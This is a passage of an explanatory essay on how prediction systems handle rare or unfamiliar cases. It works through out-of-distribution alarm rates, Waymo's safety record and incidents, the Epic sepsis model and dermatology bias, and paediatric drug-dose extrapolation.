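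Barber and colleagues adapt the method to gradual change by giving more weight to recent calibration cases. On Australian electricity data, this kept coverage near 90% during a period when the standard method's coverage fell far below that. When a scenario is missing from the data, no calibration case should get any weight. Setting every weight to zero restores the guarantee, but only because the range then includes every possible number.

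Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If one stop in 10,000 is on ice, the range could miss the true value on every icy stop and lower overall coverage by only about 0.01 percentage points.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes but raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. The expected counts for a million scenes are as follows.

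| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Only one alarm in 527 is real. If π is the share of unfamiliar scenes, *t* the share of them that the monitor catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. The monitor's AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar scenes are.

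*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect by testing one detector on three datasets. An average of 95.5% of its alarms were correct in the two datasets where most cases were real, but only 18.3% were correct in the third, where about one case in ten was real. The formula had predicted 17.7%, so developers can estimate the share of correct alarms in advance if they know how rare real cases are.

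How detectors are combined also matters. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images, assuming that 1% of the images are generated. One detector alone would be right in 57% of its alarms, but an ensemble would be right in only 13%, because it raises over nine times as many false alarms. Requiring two monitors to agree can help. If two monitors like the one in the example made independent mistakes, they would agree on about 90 real alarms and 2,500 false ones. Independence is a strong assumption, however, since the same odd lighting could trigger both.

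The 95% detection rate is also optimistic, because developers measure it on unfamiliar scenes they have collected. The monitor may do much worse on scenes nobody has thought of.

### What the alarm triggers

An alarm is useful only if responding to it is safer than carrying on. In the example, stopping at every alarm reduces harm overall only if a stop in an unfamiliar scene prevents more than 527 times the harm that an unnecessary stop causes. This may be true when the car would otherwise hit a child, but most unfamiliar scenes are not that dangerous. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the car would also stop about once every three minutes, which few passengers would accept.

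Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car retreats to. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) explains that the car typically slows down, pulls over, stops and turns on its hazard lights. Stopping is meant to reduce risk because a car that moves less is less likely to hit anything, but this reasoning assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. That assumption fails on a railway crossing, or in a narrow street that a fire engine needs to use.

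The danger may continue after the car has stopped. *Automated vehicles* (2026) considers a remote operator who has to decide what to do next. If the car is on the hard shoulder, the operator usually has time to arrange help. Elsewhere, it may be unacceptable either to leave the car, because it is in a dangerous place, or to move it, because that could cause an accident.

Gentle braking from motorway speed takes about ten seconds, so if the alarm comes late, the car can only brake hard and risk a rear-end crash. Pulling over also requires the car to find a safe place in a scene that its monitor has just flagged as unfamiliar. One solution is to give this task to a separate system. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that some designs do this, while others leave it to the driving system.

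A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which a car with a fault keeps driving with reduced abilities instead of always stopping. Similarly, a car could slow down at a weak alarm and stop only at a strong one. Driving 20% slower shortens the braking distance by 36%, which gives the car more room if the scene is dangerous.

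## Records of deployed systems on the road and in hospitals

Records of deployed systems include situations that no tester thought of. They also cover everything around the model, such as the staff who respond to a driverless car's requests for help. But nobody controls the conditions, so a record often can't show what caused a failure or how another system would have handled the same event.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026), the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. An attentive human driver might have avoided the child or hit them harder, and we can't tell which from the crash alone.

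### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are derived from its published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts, on the assumption that the human rate is known exactly.

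| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't plausibly explain reductions this large. But the intervals don't measure whether the comparison is fair, which depends on how Waymo matched the two groups.

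The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, and cover passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported. It doesn't correct the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way, which probably favours the human drivers. The method doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

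Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Its injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the rate for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think comparing Waymo with human drivers mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because the average human-driven car is old and its driver may be distracted. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, though the study doesn't separate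 out distracted drivers.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had similar results. Its researchers counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

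The two comparisons rank the cities differently. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest fall in injuries among the three biggest markets. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS's city figures include minor crashes, so they aren't directly comparable with Waymo's. The overall reduction is much better established than the figure for any one city.

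Waymo's record doesn't yet support a conclusion about deaths, as Waymo itself says. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about this far without a death just to show that it is no deadlier than average traffic. The national death rate used in that calculation also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death where 58 were expected. That is good reason for optimism, but three crashes are too few to estimate deaths separately.

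### How a good average can hide a rare failure

The size of the reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of it. Rear-end crashes fell by less than the total, so their larger share doesn't mean that Waymo has more of them per mile.

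Rarer scenes hardly affect the total. If Waymo's cars had caused 20 more injury crashes, all in one unusual kind of scene, their total would have risen from 183 to 203 and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80%. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not change either figure. Infobae also notes that Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised such totals for giving too little weight to unusual cases. The totals are still the right evidence on whether the cars reduce injuries overall, but judging how the cars handle a particular scene requires records of that scene.

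### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when it flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign from its side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account of the defect, traces this to a feature that keeps the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. In some cases, the software then classified the car as blocking the bus and moved it to let the bus proceed.

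The feature had caused no such trouble before the release. A car that drove on followed the sensible rule "Don't obstruct a bus", but it did so because it had misinterpreted what the bus was doing. It also broke the more important rule to stay put while children may be crossing. A check against the first rule alone would have approved the dangerous decision.

By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars to rank the rule for waiting for the bus above the rule for making way, and had made other improvements to their behaviour around buses. The filing mentions 12 citations from the police or other authorities and no collisions. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would also accept a restriction on the cars' use. The Austin school district had asked that the cars stay off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school.

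The software change didn't end the incidents. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. This doesn't show that the fix had no effect, since the count depends on how long each period lasted, how many miles the cars drove and how closely people were watching. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

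At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, reconstructs it from video. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

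The car stopped and asked for help, as a good monitor should, but the safe alternative failed. A test of the driving software alone would have missed this error. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the incident doesn't show that Waymo is worse than human drivers. Waymo's safety chief told reporters that its cars are safer around school buses than people are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Testing that claim would require counting how often each group meets a stopped bus and how often it passes one.

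### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars follow the usual rule of treating a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also send requests for a remote assistant to confirm what they see. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

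Waymo told the California regulator that the requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer and added to the congestion. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. City officials later counted 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections, some allegedly blocking emergency vehicles. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty for the whole fleet at any time.

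A queue like this can form suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each reach a dark traffic signal every two minutes and one in ten asks for help, 40 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If half of them ask, 200 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 60 every minute. These figures are invented, except for the number of staff. Each car may behave just as it would in a small outage, where asking for help works well, but the company had no experience of hundreds of cars needing help at once.

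The public record doesn't fully settle the cause. Waymo blames the backlog, but CBS News also reports that mobile service failed and cut cars off from their base. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that regulators were wrong to require one. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had declined at an earlier hearing to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, on the grounds that these were trade secrets.

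Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages so that they would more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. The added input reduces the cars' requests for help but may do little in a different emergency. Koopman, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

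### Roadworks and floodwater

Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have had some of their most serious trouble. In April 2026 six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

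Waymo stopped freeway driving again. New software improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. The filing doesn't state whether the better recognition came from new training examples. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but in November three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

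Roadworks are common and familiar to engineers, but the arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles varies. Correcting how a system handles the arrangement that caused one incident therefore doesn't necessarily prevent the next.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim fix that Waymo applied the same day, which used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding. Such a restriction needs no examples of floods or understanding of what the software got wrong, but it does require a forecast of where the water will be. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets.

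### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Hospitals can check a model against their own patients, a test called *external validation*. One of the best-known examples involved a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, had trained the model on data from about 405,000 hospital visits in three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals were using it.

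In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved patients who developed sepsis. The model's AUROC for separating patients with sepsis from the rest was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of stays, and only 12% of the alerts were correct.

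A doctor might accept many false alarms from a model that finds patients the staff have missed. This model found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

Sepsis is not rare and the training set was large, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) suggest a better one in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, also from Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they included its scores from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, which is when a warning is needed. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected an infection.

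Neither study shows how much harm the model did or prevented, because neither compares hospital wards with and without it. As STAT reported in October 2022, Epic later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, so the remedy was local data rather than added medical knowledge.

### Patients who are thin in the data

Dermatology gives a clearer case of underrepresentation. For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues collected 656 images of skin conditions, with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory examination of the tissue. About a third showed dark skin. They tested three models that classify lesions as benign or malignant. The table gives the AUROC.

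| Model | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Model trained on the HAM10000 images | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three had scored about 0.9 on their original tests, so much of the decline affected light skin too, perhaps because the new collection had more uncommon diseases. Each skin group had only about 50 malignant cases, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the direction was the same for every model.

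Further training on the diverse images closed the gap between light and dark skin. Expert knowledge would have been a less reliable remedy, because the dermatologists in the study also did worse on dark skin. Doctors learn from examples too, so their knowledge can be limited for the same patients who are underrepresented in the data. People had also often labelled training images by eye, so a model could learn their errors as facts.

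More recent models still have such gaps. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that learn from chest X-rays and their written reports. Across five datasets, the models missed disease more often in marginalised groups than radiologists did, and they did especially badly for Black women. A lack of examples may not be the only cause. Women are not rare in collections of chest X-rays, so the written reports or the models' use of demographic cues may also contribute.

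Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data points to growing age bias in biomedical AI*, reviewed 181 public medical imaging datasets and found that children made up just under 1% of the data. Chest X-ray models trained on adults raised more false alarms in children, especially the youngest.

### From adult doses to children's doses

Drug developers have long faced the same shortage. Testing many doses on children would expose some of them to harm, and many childhood diseases are too rare for large trials. Developers usually rely on *paediatric extrapolation*, which combines evidence from adults with knowledge of how children differ. *Extrapolation of Adult Data and Other Data in Pediatric Drug-Development Programs* (Dunne, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2011) examined 166 products with paediatric studies submitted to the US drug regulator, the FDA,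 over ten years. Developers had extrapolated efficacy from other data for 137 of them.

The dose calculation starts with *clearance*, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug in a given time. With regular dosing, the average concentration in the blood settles at

concentration = dose absorbed per hour / clearance.

To give a child the same average concentration as an adult, the doctor must therefore reduce the dose in the same proportion as clearance. A common formula is

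clearance (child) = clearance (adult) × (*W*/70)^0.75 × *M*,

where *W* is the child's weight in kilograms and *M* is the maturity of the organ that removes the drug, from 0 to 1. The power of 0.75 reflects the fact that smaller bodies clear drugs faster for their weight. A six-year-old of 20 kg has 29% of an adult's weight but 39% of the clearance.

For a drug that leaves the body only through filtration by the kidneys, a standard estimate of maturity is

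*M* = *A*^3.4 / (*A*^3.4 + 47.7^3.4),

where *A* is the child's age in weeks, counted from the mother's last period before the pregnancy. The kidneys thus reach half their adult capacity for their size at about 48 weeks, or two months after a normal birth. Rhodin, Anderson and colleagues (2009) derived this curve in *Human renal function maturation* from 923 people, from premature babies to adults. The table applies both formulas to an adult dose of 100 mg.

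| Patient | Dose in proportion to weight | Adjusted for size only | Adjusted for size and kidney maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 70 kg | 100 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| Six-year-old, 20 kg | 29 mg | 39 mg | 39 mg |
| One-year-old, 10 kg | 14 mg | 23 mg | 21 mg |
| Newborn at 40 weeks, 3.5 kg | 5.0 mg | 10.6 mg | 3.8 mg |
| Premature baby at 28 weeks, 1 kg | 1.4 mg | 4.1 mg | 0.6 mg |

Adjusting for size corrects a dose that would have been about a quarter too low for the six-year-old, but it gives the premature baby seven times the intended dose, a much worse error than dosing by weight would produce. The knowledge about size is correct but incomplete, and using it alone makes the prediction worse where the body differs most from an adult's.

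A *physiologically based* model carries out the same idea organ by organ. It treats each organ as a compartment that blood flows through, with an equation such as

*V* × d*C*/d*t* = *Q* × (*C*_in − *C*/*K*)

for an organ that does not remove the drug. Here *V* is the organ's volume, *Q* the blood flow through it, *C* the concentration of the drug in the organ, *C*_in the concentration in the arriving blood, and *K* the ratio of the two concentrations at equilibrium. The liver and kidneys have an extra term for removal. Modellers then proceed as follows:

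1. They build the model for adults and check it against concentrations measured in adults.
2. They replace the adult organ sizes, blood flows, enzyme levels and kidney function with values for children of a given age.
3. They find the dose at which the predicted concentrations match those that worked in adults.
4. They give that dose to a small number of children, measure the drug in their blood, and correct the model if the prediction was wrong.

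The drug may be new to children, but the organ sizes and maturation curves come from measurements in other children. The model uses these measurements to fill the gap in the drug's data, combining the datasets through equations that hold at any age.

### The conditions in the E11A guideline

A matching concentration is useful only if the drug then has the same effect. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, explained how to judge this in its 2024 guideline *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation*. Developers must compare the *reference population*, usually adults, with the children they want to treat in three respects: the course of the disease, how the drug behaves in the body and acts on it, and the response to treatment.

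Developers also have to state what they don't know about each and plan studies to fill the gaps. The guideline treats similarity as a matter of degree. If the evidence for similarity is strong, matching drug concentrations in children's blood to those in adults may be enough to establish efficacy. If doubts remain, developers may need a trial that measures the effect in children, possibly a smaller one that formally borrows information from adult results. If there is too little similarity, they need independent evidence from children.

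This procedure requires developers to show more than that a dose conforms to the physiological model. They also have to justify using the model for these patients and this disease, which an argument from conformity can leave out. In the last modelling step, a few blood samples can correct a wrong clearance estimate before many children receive the drug. Carmakers can rarely complete an equivalent step, because nobody may arrange near-collisions to correct a wrong assumption about pedestrians.

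### Predictions compared with results in children

Extrapolation works best for patients who differ little from adults. Momper, Mulugeta and colleagues (2013) found in *Adolescent Dosing and Labeling Since the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007* that 87 of 92 products approved for both adolescents and adults had equivalent doses for the two groups.

Epilepsy is a good test of extrapolating efficacy from adults to children, because researchers had run trials in both. *Efficacy of antiepileptic drugs in adults predicts efficacy in children* (Pellock, Carman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the trials on seizures that start in one part of the brain. Compared with placebo, adding a drug to existing treatment reduced seizures by 7–59% in the adult groups and by 11–31% in groups of children aged 2 to 18. The reduction was statistically significant in 40 of 46 adult groups and all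 6 groups of children. There were too few trials to judge efficacy in children under two. The FDA has since accepted adult trials as evidence that such drugs work in older children, though studies of dose and safety in those children are still needed.

Children with depression can respond differently from adults to the same drugs. Tricyclic antidepressants help many adults, but in *Efficacy of tricyclic drugs in treating child and adolescent depression*, Hazell, O'Connell and colleagues (1995) combined 12 trials in children and adolescents and found no significant benefit over placebo. Even a perfect prediction of the drug's concentration in a child's blood would not have revealed this.

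Newborns are the hardest group to predict doses for. Their kidneys and liver enzymes mature quickly and at different rates, so misjudging maturity by a few weeks can change the dose considerably. In *Allometric Scaling of Clearance in Paediatric Patients*, Calvier, Krekels and colleagues (2017) simulated many hypothetical drugs. They found that scaling clearance by body weight to the power of 0.75 was reasonably accurate in children over about five but could be badly wrong in younger ones. They treated the results of a detailed physiological model as the truth, so the study shows where the simple formula departs from that model but not how accurate the model is.

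Doctors learned about immature livers in the 1950s through the deaths of premature babies given the antibiotic chloramphenicol at doses that seemed reasonable for their weight. The babies' livers did not yet have the enzyme activity needed to convert the drug into a form the body can excrete, so it accumulated. *Fatal Circulatory Collapse in Premature Infants Receiving Chloramphenicol* (Burns, Hodgman and Cass, 1959) reported that babies who received the drug died about three times as often as untreated ones. A modern model would include the missing enzyme activity, but only because researchers have since measured it.

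Even the right concentration can be more dangerous in a young child. In *Valproic acid hepatic fatalities*, Dreifuss, Santilli and colleagues (1987) reviewed deaths from liver failure among American patients taking the epilepsy drug valproate. The risk was about 1 in 500 for children under two who also took other epilepsy drugs, compared with 1 in 37,000 for patients of all ages who took valproate alone. Both age and the other drugs probably contributed to the difference. Under the E11A guideline, developers should therefore consider harms specific to children, such as effects on growth and developing organs, because adult trials may contain no examples of them.
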